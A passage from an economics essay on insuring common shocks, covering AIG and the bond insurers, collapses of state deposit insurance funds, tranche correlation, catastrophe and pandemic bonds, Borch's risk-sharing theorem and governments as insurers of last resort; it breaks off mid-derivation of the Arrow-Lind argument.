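Collateral calls alone may not explain AIG's failure. The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac are a useful comparison, because most of their contracts did not require them to post collateral when prices fell. Both companies began in the 1970s by guaranteeing the bonds of American cities and states. If a city missed a payment, the insurer would make it on the original schedule. Defaults on these bonds were rare. Both insurers had the top credit rating, AAA, so any bond they guaranteed had it too. They later extended their guarantees to mortgage securities and to the safest claims on CDOs.

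As mortgage losses grew, rating agencies removed both companies' AAA ratings in 2008. The bonds they had guaranteed, including those of cities that had nothing to do with mortgages, lost the benefit of those ratings. Customers had little reason to pay for a guarantee from a company with a doubtful rating, so the insurers lost most of their new business just as claims were rising.

The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac did not face collateral calls, so they declined over years rather than days. MBIA moved its municipal guarantees into a separate company in 2009, and banks that held its other guarantees sued because the move left less money to pay their claims. In March 2010, Wisconsin's insurance regulator took control of Ambac's most troubled policies and suspended payments on them. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy that November. The extra time could not protect customers, because the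 insurers had guaranteed too many securities that depended on the same housing market.

### State deposit insurance funds

Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails. The federal government insures most American deposits, but some states once let savings institutions insure each other through private funds. *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds* (1994), a Cleveland Fed paper, lists failures of such funds in Mississippi in 1976, Nebraska and California in 1983, Ohio and Maryland in 1985, Utah and Colorado in 1987, and Rhode Island in 1991.

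Ohio's fund failed because of one member, Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, which had close dealings with a Florida securities firm that collapsed in March 1985. Home State's loss was larger than the whole fund. Depositors at other members realised that nothing was left to protect them and began to withdraw their money, so the governor temporarily closed about 70 institutions. Two months later, depositors in Maryland rushed to withdraw from Old Court Savings and Loan after reports of mismanagement there. The runs spread to other members of Maryland's fund, and the governor limited withdrawals to $1,000 a month.

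Neither crisis began with a common shock. In each case, the insurer's failure created one by giving depositors at every member a reason to withdraw at the same time, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

Rhode Island's fund, the Rhode Island Share and Deposit Indemnity Corporation, was in a weaker position from the start. *Lessons from the Rhode Island Banking Crisis* (Pulkkinen and Rosengren, 1993) describes a small fund in a small state, whose members had lent heavily for real estate and controlled the fund that was supposed to supervise them. Stronger institutions were leaving for federal insurance, and left faster after the failures in Ohio and Maryland, while the large, weak ones stayed. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Holidays & Fund Suspensions*, the fund responded by covering a more diverse group of institutions and larger accounts, up to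 $500,000 for members that paid extra.

Two members then closed, which exhausted the fund. On January 1, 1991, the state's new governor closed the remaining 45 institutions. This froze 10% of the state's deposits and the accounts of 300,000 people, about a third of its residents. Some depositors waited nearly three years to recover all their money.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Ohio Banking Crisis* argued that these failures are weak evidence about private insurance. Ohio law allowed the fund to insure only state-chartered savings institutions, so it could not spread its risk more widely. A national fund could easily have absorbed the loss from Home State, but it could not protect against trouble at savings institutions across the country. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation insured such institutions nationwide and, unlike the state funds, had the federal government behind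 it. By February 1989 it could effectively take on no new failures.

### How tranches concentrate aggregate risk

AIG and the bond insurers thought they were covering very safe securities. Many of these were tranches, which are claims on a pool of debts that take losses in a fixed order. A senior tranche loses money only after the junior tranches are worthless. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A junior claim on the pair fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim fails only if both do.

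If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of failing. If they always coincide, it has a 10% chance, the same as either bond. For a correlation ρ between the defaults, the chance is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

which comes to 3.7% at a correlation of 0.3. The junior claim becomes safer at the same time. Its chance of failing drops from 19% when defaults are independent to 16.3% at a correlation of 0.3 and 10% at a correlation of 1. The two chances always add up to 20%, because tranches determine who takes a loss and do not change how large the loss will be on average.

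A larger pool makes the senior tranche look much safer, provided defaults are independent. Suppose 100 equal mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, with nothing recovered, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 12 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 700. Now suppose each mortgage's chance of default is 3% in normal times and 23% in a slump, and a slump has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring. The average chance of default for each mortgage is still 5%, but the senior tranche now loses money in almost every slump.

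| | Independent defaults | Defaults that cluster in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given mortgage defaults | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses money, 100 mortgages | 0.15% | 10% |
| The same chance, 10,000 mortgages | practically zero | 10% |
| Expected loss on the senior tranche, 100 mortgages | 0.002% | 1.25% |

As in Vasicek's model of loan losses, adding more mortgages does not remove the effect of a slump. A single mortgage carries mostly individual risk, but a senior tranche on 10,000 mortgages carries almost only aggregate risk, so its owner has in effect sold insurance against a slump.

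Banks then pooled tranches from many pools and divided these into new tranches, which were far more sensitive to mistakes. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years. In each pool, the middle tranche took losses between 6% and 12% and barely qualified as investment grade. They then combined the 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way. The new middle tranche earned a AAA rating because the simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated.

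That rating depended on very precise estimates. If the true chance of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the repackaged tranche fell from AAA to the edge of investment grade. At 10%, it lost half of its expected payoff. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff by a quarter. The senior tranches of the original 40 pools lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff at a 10% default rate. But by 2006, 55% of CDOs by value held other structured securities, up from 2.6% in 1998.

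Mortgages were also less suitable for pooling than the simulated bonds, because a typical pool contained loans from similar places and years. The rating agencies did not allow for this enough. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call in March 2007 with Fitch, one of the three main agencies. According to the investor, Fitch's staff said their model assumed rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Of 30 originally AAA-rated tranches of CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were later downgraded to "junk" (below investment grade).

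### Whether investors received enough for the risk

A rating, even an accurate one, measures how likely a security is to default, or how much it is likely to lose, but not whether the loss will come during a slump. A catastrophe bond that fails after a hurricane and a senior tranche that fails in a depression can have the same rating. Investors should demand a higher return on the tranche, because it fails when their other investments are also losing money.

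Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007; final version 2009), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, tested whether investors had received that higher return. They studied tranches of the CDX, an index of credit default swaps on 125 American companies with good credit ratings, from September 2004 to September 2007. They compared the tranches with stock market options, which also pay out in a crash.

The method starts from state prices. A state price is what investors pay today for $1 that they will receive only if a particular outcome occurs. Suppose a market crash has a 1% chance, but a contract that pays $1 only after a crash costs three cents. Investors are then paying three times the expected payment for crash insurance, a markup of 3. If q(s) is the state price of outcome s, the value of any security is

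value = sum over all s of q(s) × (expected payment if s occurs)

Coval and colleagues obtained the state prices from five-year options on the S&P 500. To estimate payments on the tranches, they used a default model like Vasicek's, with the stock market as the factor common to all companies. They adjusted the model every day to match the price of insuring the whole credit index. They then simulated defaults at each possible level of the stock market and worked out what each tranche would pay.

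By this calculation, investors in AAA tranches could have earned four to five times as much by taking comparable risks in the options market. The most junior tranche, which took the first 3% of losses, paid more than the model predicted. The other tranches paid about as much as ordinary company bonds with similar ratings, which suggested to Coval and colleagues that investors had looked only at the rating. The result held for most tranches even when they assumed the stock market could not fall by more than 60%. They acknowledged that options and company bonds might both have been mispriced instead of the tranches.

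In *On the Relative Pricing of Long Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) found this hard to believe because hedge funds and large investment banks traded heavily in both CDX tranches and options, and should have noticed such a large difference. They also found it strange that junior tranches, which speculators bought, should be too cheap. They traced the result to two features of the earlier model.

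Coval and colleagues' model let companies default only at the end of the five years. In reality some default sooner, and a few early defaults can wipe out the most junior tranche before its owner has collected much income. Ignoring early defaults makes that tranche look too safe. Because the model still has to match the price of the whole index, it then assigns too much of the risk to the senior tranches.

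The other was how much risk was specific to individual companies. Investors were paying more for short-term protection on good companies than a model with only gradual changes in value could explain. They evidently feared that a company might collapse suddenly for reasons of its own. When Collin-Dufresne and colleagues added sudden individual losses and matched the price of protection over every period, instead of only five years, less of the total risk was common to all companies. This made widespread defaults and losses on senior tranches less likely. The new model closely predicted the pre-crisis prices of all the tranches, although the researchers had not used those prices to set its parameters.

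The model did less well once the crisis began. The annual cost of insuring the safest CDX tranche, which lost money only if losses on the index exceeded 30%, rose from about $500 to $10,000 per $1 million. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues could reproduce this rise only by adding the possibility of a catastrophic fall in the market. Traded options did not cover falls that large, so the researchers had to set the probability of such a fall from the price of the safest tranche. The model could then help explain the prices of the other tranches, but it could not show whether the price of the safest one was reasonable.

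Seo and Wachter (2018), in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?*, tried to avoid this circularity by building a model in which the chance of an economic disaster changes over time. They set its main parameters from data on consumption and from the extra return that investors earn on shares over safe assets, without using CDX prices. They used the prices of one-month stock options to estimate how the chance of disaster had moved. The model accounted for the prices of senior tranches before and during the crisis. When the extra return on shares was set lower, the model predicted far too low a price for senior protection, so the result depends on how much investors dislike disasters in general. The model also has trouble matching option prices and share prices over time, which makes its estimates of the chance of disaster less certain.

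I think the later papers are more convincing about tranches of corporate debt, although a model that matches prices cannot prove that investors understood the risk.

Investors seem to have received roughly the going rate for insuring against a slump. Few of the companies in the index defaulted, and investors in the senior tranches never had to pay for defaults.

None of these three papers tested the prices of the mortgage CDOs that ruined AIG and Ambac, but the evidence on those securities points to misjudgement. Rating models assumed that house prices would keep rising, AIG's executives expected the securities to pay in full, and AAA tranches fell to junk within about a year. Buyers underestimated both how many mortgages would default and how likely they were to default together. A fairer fee would have compensated AIG's shareholders better for the risk, but it would have done little for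 AIG's customers, since the company had only $96 billion of equity behind $1.59 trillion of assets and insured debt.

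## The case that capital markets can carry the risk at a price

Some economists think insurers could cover most of the risks that people call uninsurable if they held enough capital to pay the claims, which AIG and the bond insurers failed to do. Insurers turn this business down because keeping idle capital is expensive. If these economists are right, the remedy is to find cheaper ways of drawing on investors' wealth. The remaining question is how much investors would charge.

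### Why insurers do not keep the money ready

Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, asked why private insurers in the United States were failing to cover natural catastrophes. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, 93% of insurers in California either stopped selling home insurance or strictly limited it, according to Reimer's synopsis of their 1997 article, *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*. Demand was high and the usual obstacles to insurance were weak, since homeowners cannot cause an earthquake and know no more than insurers about when the next one will come. Jaffee and Russell concluded that the problem was timing. Insurers collect premiums steadily but face losses all at once, so they need a large stock of capital from the beginning.

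Several American institutions made that stock costly to hold. Accounting rules did not let an insurer set up a reserve for a disaster that had not yet happened, so the premiums from a quiet year counted as profit. The government taxed that profit at 35%, the federal rate at the time, so an insurer could keep only $650 of each $1,000 it meant to save. A company with a lot of spare cash also attracted takeover bids from buyers who wanted the cash for something else, so managers who feared losing control held less. State regulators were reluctant to let a company that looked rich raise its prices.

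Correlation creates the need for capital in this account, but the institutions determine much of what that capital costs. In the example where the event strikes all 10,000 firms, the insurer needs $99,000 of capital per policy, and an 8% return on it pushes the markup to nearly 9. Shareholders ask for something like 8% from companies whose profits rise and fall with the economy. If the event were unrelated to the economy, investors with varied portfolios could accept the return on government bonds plus enough to cover the expected loss. The insurer could hold the capital in government bonds and keep most of the interest after tax. If the bonds paid 4% and the interest were taxed at 21%, the tax would cost about $830 per policy, and the markup would be 1.8.

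Jaffee, in *Commentary* (2006), also pointed to the private interests of managers. A catastrophe that bankrupts one insurer does little harm to a shareholder who owns a hundred companies, but it ends the career of the manager who accepted the risk. The president of Allstate, a large home insurer, said in 2005 that the federal government should handle rare and very costly events. Warren Buffett's companies, by contrast, had pledged several billion dollars in 1996 to reinsure California earthquakes. Jaffee thought it significant that Buffett's firms and Lloyd's of London, the other willing seller he named, had structures that avoided the usual conflict between managers and owners.

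Jaffee did not think capital costs explained everything, because fifteen years earlier the United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism cover even though capital had a cost then too. He also blamed customers who underestimate the danger, and losses so extreme that splitting a portfolio between two risks can be riskier than holding one. He gave less weight to the lack of past data, because insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch.

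His argument depends on his stated premise that catastrophes are mostly unrelated to investors' other holdings. This is roughly true of a Florida hurricane, but false of a banking crisis and partly false of a pandemic. For those two risks, some of the 8% would remain even if governments removed every tax and accounting obstacle.

### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond avoids many of these costs by keeping the money outside the insurer. Tomunen (2019) describes the usual arrangement in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of cover against Florida hurricanes for three years. It sets up a separate company solely for this contract, typically in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. The company sells $100 million of bonds to investors and puts the cash into safe assets such as government bills. The insurer pays the company a regular premium, and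 the company passes this and the interest on the bills to the investors. If no qualifying hurricane strikes, the investors get their $100 million back at the end. If one does, the company sells the bills and pays the insurer, and the investors lose some or all of their money.

Here the full sum is in place from the first day, whereas AIG's customers had to demand collateral as prices fell. Neither the insurer's managers nor a takeover bidder can use it. Investors give up little by locking the money away because they still earn the interest on the bills.

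The contract must define which events trigger a payout. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), 81% of new bonds by value in the second quarter of 2026 based payouts on the insurer's own losses. Such payouts closely match what the insurer needs, but the losses take time to establish, and an insurer that expects investors to pay may be generous with claims. Only about 3% of the new bonds had a parametric trigger, such as a wind speed at a given weather station. These bonds pay faster, but an insurer can suffer heavy losses from a storm that just misses the threshold and receive nothing.

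The average new bond that quarter paid investors 6.63% a year on top of the interest on the collateral, against an expected loss of about 2.9%. On $100 million of cover, the insurer would pay $6.6 million a year for an expected payout of $2.9 million. The premium was 2.29 times the expected loss, less than half the multiple of 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023.

The catastrophe bond market was around $5 billion at the end of 2005. By late November 2026 investors held $67.6 billion of these bonds, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. A week or so earlier, Evans (2026) had reported in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* that the market had passed $66 billion for the first time.

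That last figure comes from Lakdawalla and Zanjani's *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer* (2006). They thought the design paradoxical because it abandons pooling. In their example, one customer has a 10% chance of losing $100 and another has a 1% chance. An insurer with $150 can pay both in full unless they lose in the same year, so it covers more than 99 cents of every dollar of expected claims. Two separate bonds would tie up $200. Bonds can still help a customer whose losses tend to coincide with other people's, because the insurer is more likely to run out of money when that customer claims.

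The paradox mostly disappears for a common shock. If the two customers always lose together, an insurer also needs $200, so the bond ties up no more money than an insurer would.

### Bonds for pandemics

Legal scholars have proposed using catastrophe bonds to cover the income that firms lose in a pandemic. The government would require businesses to buy pandemic insurance, because many would otherwise save the premium and wait for a bailout. Insurers would sell the policies and pass part of the risk to investors through bonds like those that cover hurricanes. The World Bank had already sold pandemic bonds in 2017, though donor countries paid the premiums. The proposal would hedge only part of the risk, and the government might share the losses.

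In mid-2026, investors covering natural disasters accepted a margin of 3.74% a year above expected losses. At that margin, full cover for the $4.5 trillion loss forecast in 2020 would cost about $280 billion to $320 billion a year, assuming a pandemic every 30 to 40 years. That is 2.1 to 2.5 times expected losses, compared with 3.3 to 4.1 times if insurers' capital earns an 8% return. Tomunen puts the world's financial assets in the hundreds of trillions of dollars, so investors have enough wealth to absorb the loss. But all the catastrophe bonds outstanding in November 2026 would have covered 1.5% of it, and investors are unlikely to accept the same margin for a risk that also threatens their shares.

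Supporters of pandemic bonds reply that pandemics start as randomly as storms do, so the bonds' returns would not depend on the stock market in years without a pandemic. They also point out that investors would know a pandemic could hurt their shares too, and would demand a higher return for that risk. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the price of hurricane cover is only a lower limit on the price of pandemic cover.

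### What sharing cannot remove

A theorem that the Norwegian economist Karl Borch published in 1962 sets a limit on every scheme of this kind. Consider any group of people who dislike risk and can make any contracts they like with one another. Once they have no mutually beneficial trades left, what each person has in a given year depends only on the group's total that year, and no longer on whose house burned or whose business closed. Formally, in every state of the world s,

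λ₁u₁′(c₁(s)) = λ₂u₂′(c₂(s)) = … = λₙuₙ′(cₙ(s))

where cᵢ(s) is what person i consumes, uᵢ′ is the value to that person of one more dollar, and λᵢ is a fixed weight that reflects how much the person brought to the bargain. A dollar is worth more to people who have less. If the total shrinks, someone must consume less, which raises that person's term in the equation, and the terms can stay equal only if everyone else consumes less too. So after perfect sharing, everybody still bears part of an aggregate loss. People who tolerate risk better bear more of it.

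For example, suppose there are equal numbers of restaurant workers and software developers, and each earns $100,000 in an ordinary year. A pandemic, with a 2% chance each year, cuts a restaurant worker's income to $40,000 and a developer's to $90,000. Assume both have logarithmic utility, so that each ends up with a fixed fraction of their combined income.

| Income | Ordinary year | Pandemic year |
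|---|---|---|
| Restaurant worker, no sharing | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Software developer, no sharing | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Restaurant worker, perfect sharing | $99,230 | $64,500 |
| Software developer, perfect sharing | $100,770 | $65,500 |
| Total for the pair | $200,000 | $130,000 |

Sharing cuts the restaurant worker's loss from 60% to 35%, the same percentage by which the pair's combined total falls. No contract can remove the remaining loss for both of them. The restaurant worker pays the developer $770 in each ordinary year and receives $24,500 in a pandemic. A payment of $500 would match the odds, so the markup is a factor of about 1.5. It comes purely from scarcity, because the two have less to share in a pandemic. If both disliked risk more strongly, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 4 instead of 1, the markup would be 5.6. A very high price for cover therefore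 does not prove that a market is working badly.

The actual loss in 2020 was much smaller, about 3.5% of world output. If everyone had shared that loss, the same calculation with a coefficient of 4 would give a markup of only 1.15. This supports the capital-market view, because it implies that most of the price insurers would need comes from imperfect sharing. But calculations like this predict much lower returns on stocks than investors have received, so 1.15 is probably too low.

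The example also assumes that the developer pays. In a pandemic year, the developer would owe $24,500 just after losing $10,000 of income. A catastrophe bond secures the payment by collecting it in advance, and a government could collect it through taxes. A government can also borrow to spread the loss over later years, which the two workers cannot do between themselves.

### Insuring the individual part and sharing the rest

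If everyone must bear part of the common loss anyway, an insurer can write this into the contract. Doherty and Dionne argued in *Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk* (1993) that an efficient policy fully protects each customer against being unluckier than other customers, but makes all customers share the group's overall result through a dividend after quiet years and a levy after costly ones. A mutual insurer can do this naturally because its customers are also its owners.

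In the version of the 10,000-firm example where a crisis comes once a century, a conventional insurer's markup was 3.5. A mutual's markup would be close to 1, because it can bill its members after a crisis and so needs almost no capital. If it charges each firm $1,000, it has claims of about $700 per member in an ordinary year and returns $300. In the crisis year, when 32% of the firms have a loss, claims are about $32,000 per member, and it asks each for another $31,000. Members give up certainty about the cost of a crisis. They have replaced a 32% chance of losing $100,000 in a crisis with a sure loss of $32,000, which a firm that would survive either way may prefer.

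The weak point is collecting the levy. More than two thirds of the firms would owe $31,000 for a disaster that had not struck them, during the worst year of the century. If none of those firms paid, each firm with a loss would receive about $3,100, all of it from premiums. Members could avoid the levy only by finding outsiders to bear it.

Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu proved in *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996) that mutual policies, combined with one security for each state of the whole economy, can achieve the same result as a separate contract for every possible outcome. With 10,000 firms that each either have a loss or do not, there would be 2 to the power of 10,000 such contracts, far too many to be practical. The example has only two states of the whole economy, ordinary and crisis. Members who fear the levy could buy a security that pays in a crisis from outsiders who mind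 a crisis less.

*The Future of Global Reinsurance* (1996) recalls a 1992 recommendation for a similar instrument, a contract on how often catastrophes occur. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced catastrophe futures soon afterwards, but Reimer notes they traded very lightly because few people wanted to take the side that loses money in a disaster.

### How well investors share risk in practice

If investors shared disaster risk as Borch's theorem describes, a hurricane bond would pay little more than its expected loss, because even a terrible hurricane destroys only a tiny share of the world's wealth. Prices have generally been much higher. Froot and O'Connell, in *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, studied American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994 and found that it usually cost more than its fair value, particularly after large disasters. A hurricane uses up reinsurers' capital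 without making another hurricane much more likely, and Froot and O'Connell concluded that the high cost of replacing capital was an important cause of the high prices.

Catastrophe bonds avoid most of the tax and takeover problems that Jaffee and Russell described. Yet the 675 bonds that Tomunen studied paid an average of 7.3% a year above the interest on their collateral, more than three times their expected loss of 2.3%. Those problems therefore cannot fully explain the markup.

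Tomunen's own explanation starts from who holds the bonds. American rules restrict trading to institutions with more than $100 million under management, and specialist funds hold most of the market. Such a fund owns little besides disaster risk. Its manager will dislike a bond that fails along with the fund's other bonds, even if the same bond would be harmless in an ordinary pension portfolio. In Tomunen's model this gives

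expected excess return on bond i = βᵢ × expected excess return on all catastrophe bonds

where the excess return is what investors earn beyond the safe interest rate after expected losses, and βᵢ measures how closely the losses on bond i follow those on the whole market. If ordinary diversified investors set the prices, both sides would be zero. Tomunen estimated each βᵢ from 500,000 simulated years of disasters and found that it explained 71% of the variation in expected returns. Tomunen's published version (2025) reports the same figure. The measure captures how badly a bond fits the funds' existing holdings. It does not capture whether the funds are short of money at the time, although the evidence from reinsurance suggests that this matters too.

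The model also predicts that the overall excess return will fall as outsiders become more willing to entrust money to the funds. That happened after the 2008 crisis, when pension funds seeking higher returns invested heavily. The markup has halved again since 2023, and Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026) finds that spreads are back to their lows from before Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022. More capital makes cover cheaper, as the capital-market view predicts. But the market took about thirty years to get this far, and insurers still pay more than twice the expected loss for cover that widely diversified investors could provide at almost no markup.

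Dieckmann (2011), in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market*, disputes that this risk is so harmless. Quarterly returns on catastrophe bonds had a correlation of 0.41 with returns on risky corporate bonds and 0.28 with consumption growth. Four catastrophe bonds lost money when Lehman Brothers failed, because their issuers had put some of the collateral into poor securities. Dieckmann argues that investors were pricing in disasters larger than any so far, and that a shock of 1% to 3% of consumption would explain the spreads if people are very averse to a fall in their usual standard of living.

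Tomunen found no significant correlation between catastrophe bonds and shares, risky company bonds or mortgage securities in data from 2005 on, and no systematic effect of disasters on consumption or output in 13 countries over 66 years. For hurricanes, I find this more persuasive than Dieckmann's argument because the record is far longer. The dispute matters less for pandemics, because a bond that pays out when world output drops by 3.5% would be expensive on either view. On Dieckmann's reasoning, a possible 1% to 3% fall in consumption is already enough to double or triple the price of a bond. On Tomunen's, the pandemic bond would be expensive until many ordinary investors were willing to hold it.

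### Capital insurance for banks

In *Rethinking Capital Regulation* (2008), Kashyap, Rajan and Stein applied the idea of full funding to financial crises by proposing to let banks buy capital that arrives only in a crisis. Regulators could instead make banks hold more equity at all times, but bank shareholders resist this because they fear managers will waste spare money in good years. The insurers Jaffee and Russell described held too little capital for related reasons.

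Suppose a bank buys $10 billion of this cover from a pension fund. The fund places $10 billion of government bonds in a locked account, so unlike AIG, it has set aside everything it could owe from the start. It keeps the interest and collects a yearly fee from the bank. If losses across the banking system pass a set level during the policy's term, the bank receives the bonds and never has to repay them. Otherwise the fund takes them back. The trigger can exclude the bank's own losses, so that the bank cannot cause a payout by lending recklessly.

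Borch's limit applies less strictly to a banking crisis than to a pandemic. The two workers shared a fixed total, but part of the loss in a banking crisis comes from the banks' own reactions, such as the asset sales that AIG's failure could have forced on its customers. If new capital makes such sales unnecessary, the total loss shrinks, and the pension fund's savers may lose less on their other investments than without the policy.

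The price is a serious obstacle. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, the expected payment is $200 million a year, but the fund would charge more because it would lose its bonds just as its shares were falling. At three times the expected payment, the bank would pay $600 million a year. A seller that set nothing aside could charge less, as AIG did, so banks would choose the weaker promise unless regulators required full funding.

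Timing the payout is also difficult. AIG's collateral shortfall nearly tripled over one weekend, while banks report losses quarterly. A low trigger might have led to a payout before September 2008, since banks had been reporting mortgage losses for a year, but it would also lead to payouts in milder downturns, which would raise the fee.

A system-wide trigger gives each bank a reason to take the same risks as its rivals, because a bank receives $10 billion if it fails along with others and nothing if it fails alone. That could make a common shock more likely. Regulators would have to monitor the risks that banks share, which is harder than checking that a locked account contains the right bonds.

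### Cyberattacks and AI failures

Cyber risk is now a test of whether investors will accept a common shock that does not come from nature. A flaw in widely used software can disable firms in many countries on the same day, so an insurer gains little by spreading its customers around the world. Catastrophe bonds covered some cyber risk in the first half of 2026, and Brad Adderley, a lawyer who arranges such deals, told Artemis that it now appears regularly. But new bonds for everything outside property disasters and mortgages, a group that includes cyber, terrorism and health costs, came to only $385 million, about 2% of the half-year's total and 41% less than a year earlier.

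Insurers are mostly still limiting what they owe for failures of AI systems. Thousands of firms may rely on the same model, and one error could lead to claims from all of them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few insurers sell separate policies for losses from AI errors, but AI failures are not on Artemis's list of risks covered by bonds in the first half of 2026.

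## The case for the state as insurer of last resort

A mutual insurer can manage with almost no capital if it bills its members after a crisis, but members who escaped the loss may refuse to pay. A government can force everyone to pay afterwards. It can also require people to join a scheme beforehand, borrow when lenders no longer trust companies, and leave part of the debt to later generations. Supporters of public insurance argue that a state can therefore cover losses that private companies could cover only at several times the expected cost.

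Governments taxed and borrowed on a huge scale in the last two crises. In October 2008 the US Congress authorised $700 billion to support banks and other companies, and the Treasury eventually paid out about $440 billion of it. A few months later Congress added a stimulus that the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost $787 billion. The European Commission counted €1.6 trillion of aid to banks from October 2008 to the end of 2011, about three quarters of it in guarantees and other help with short-term funding.

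The pandemic cost far more. The International Monetary Fund calculated that by the end of 2020 governments had announced $7.8 trillion of extra spending and tax relief, plus $6 trillion of loans, guarantees and share purchases. The $7.8 trillion alone is nearly five times the capital of the world's property and casualty insurers and more than twice the roughly $3 trillion fall in world output that year. Government support is a poor guide to what insurance claims would have been, because some of the money paid for health care or went to people who had lost no income, and some of it kept output from falling further.

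### Catastrophes and cataclysms

In *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999) distinguished losses that threaten single insurers from losses that threaten the whole industry. A catastrophe, in their sense, is too large for one insurer but does not threaten the rest of the market, so reinsurers can spread it. A cataclysm strains the reserves of insurers and reinsurers worldwide. They set the threshold at $5 billion of insured losses, a figure they admitted was arbitrary and that is now much too low. Their more general definition of a cataclysm, a loss that is large compared with the insurance pool for that kind of risk, still applies and clearly includes a pandemic that closes businesses.

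Private insurers find it hard to save for a cataclysm. The customers of a mutual insurer tend to regard a large reserve as their own money and press the company to distribute it. Saving also takes too long. Cutler and Zeckhauser calculate that an insurer preparing for a loss ten times its normal yearly claims would have to charge 50% extra for twenty years. The insurer could try to borrow against future premiums, but lenders might wait a century to be repaid, and customers could meanwhile move to a competitor without the debt.

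Lloyd's of London had something like a power to tax, because wealthy individuals pledged everything they owned to pay its claims. They could keep their money invested until Lloyd's needed it. When claims for asbestos and other liabilities grew rapidly, Lloyd's exhausted its ability to borrow, and many backers were angry at losing much of their wealth. Lloyd's then limited what outside investors could lose, which probably made its promises less secure.

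A government can borrow more easily than a private insurer because lenders know it can raise taxes. It can also make insurance compulsory, so that the most exposed firms are not the only ones buying cover. Cutler and Zeckhauser add that governments usually pay after a cataclysm whether or not they have promised to, so they may as well collect premiums first. By 1996, eight countries on their list had public reinsurance, mostly for natural disasters and never for epidemics.

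Public reinsurance might also improve the government's decisions. Private insurers fear that officials would keep businesses closed longer if insurance companies were paying. A state that reinsures lost income has to pay for its own closure orders, so it has less reason to prolong them.

The state would find it hard to set the premium. The California Earthquake Authority, a public body that insures homes, wanted reinsurance for its losses between $7 billion and $8.5 billion. It put the chance of reaching that level at 1.2%, which implied a fair premium of $18 million. Warren Buffett sold it the cover for $161 million a year, about nine times as much. Cutler and Zeckhauser suggested that a government reinsuring $100 billion of losses could sell 1% of the risk to investors in small slices and charge insurers the price those investors set. For a pandemic, however, that price would include the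 high return investors want for tying up scarce capital, a cost the state might otherwise avoid. If the state charged nine times the expected loss, few firms would be better off than with a private policy.

### Government as a manager of risk

History gives some support to the argument. Moss (2008), in *Risk, Responsibility, and the Role of Government*, describes how a government can shift a risk from one party to another, spread it through public or compulsory insurance, or reduce it through regulation. In 1811 New York passed a general law limiting the liability of shareholders in manufacturing companies, which shifted the risk of failure to creditors. In 1898 Congress passed a permanent bankruptcy law that gave debtors a way to start afresh. It created federal deposit insurance in 1933 and Social Security in 1935.

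Public expectations also changed. In 1887 President Grover Cleveland vetoed aid for Texas drought victims, arguing that people should support the government, not the reverse. In 2005 President George W. Bush signed a $10.5 billion aid package within days of Hurricane Katrina and called it a down payment. After the financial crisis, Moss (2009) wrote that Americans saw the government "almost universally as an insurer of last resort" in hard times.

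Moss gives several reasons why private markets handle some risks badly. Buyers and sellers may know different things, and people underestimate dangers to themselves. For a common shock, the most important reason is that any private company can fail before it has to pay. A speaker at the Social Security hearings told Congress that the government "expects to be a going concern indefinitely". Neither Rhode Island's deposit insurance fund in 1991 nor AIG in September 2008 could credibly say the same.

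Bank runs largely disappeared in the United States after 1933, and Moss treats deposit insurance as one of the great successes of public risk management, although he concedes that it encouraged reckless lending by savings institutions in the 1980s. But a credible deposit guarantee prevents much of the loss it covers, because depositors who trust it have no reason to run, whereas a promise to replace firms' income does nothing to stop a virus. Social Security mostly covers individual risks, such as outliving one's savings. These examples are good evidence that people trust government promises, but weaker evidence that a government can absorb a large common loss cheaply.

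### Spreading a loss over every taxpayer

When an insurer runs out of money, customers with losses bear the shortfall. In the mutual, they would receive only about $3,100 each if nobody paid the levy. A state guarantee turns that levy into a tax on all 10,000 firms, so those with losses receive the full $100,000. Charpentier and Le Maux (2014), in *Natural catastrophe insurance*, show that people who dislike risk prefer the guarantee because it spreads the same shortfall equally among policyholders. People in safer regions may not, if premiums do not reflect their lower risk. For the same reason, a software company that can operate through a lockdown might object to sharing a scheme with restaurants.

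In 1970 the economists Arrow and Lind went much further and argued that a state can often ignore risk altogether. They were discussing public investments, but their reasoning applies equally to a loss. Suppose the state takes on a loss Z and divides it among n taxpayers. A person facing a small risk would pay about ½A times its variance to be rid of the uncertainty, where A measures how much the person dislikes risk. Each share is Z/n, and its variance is Var(Z)/n². All the taxpayers together would therefore pay

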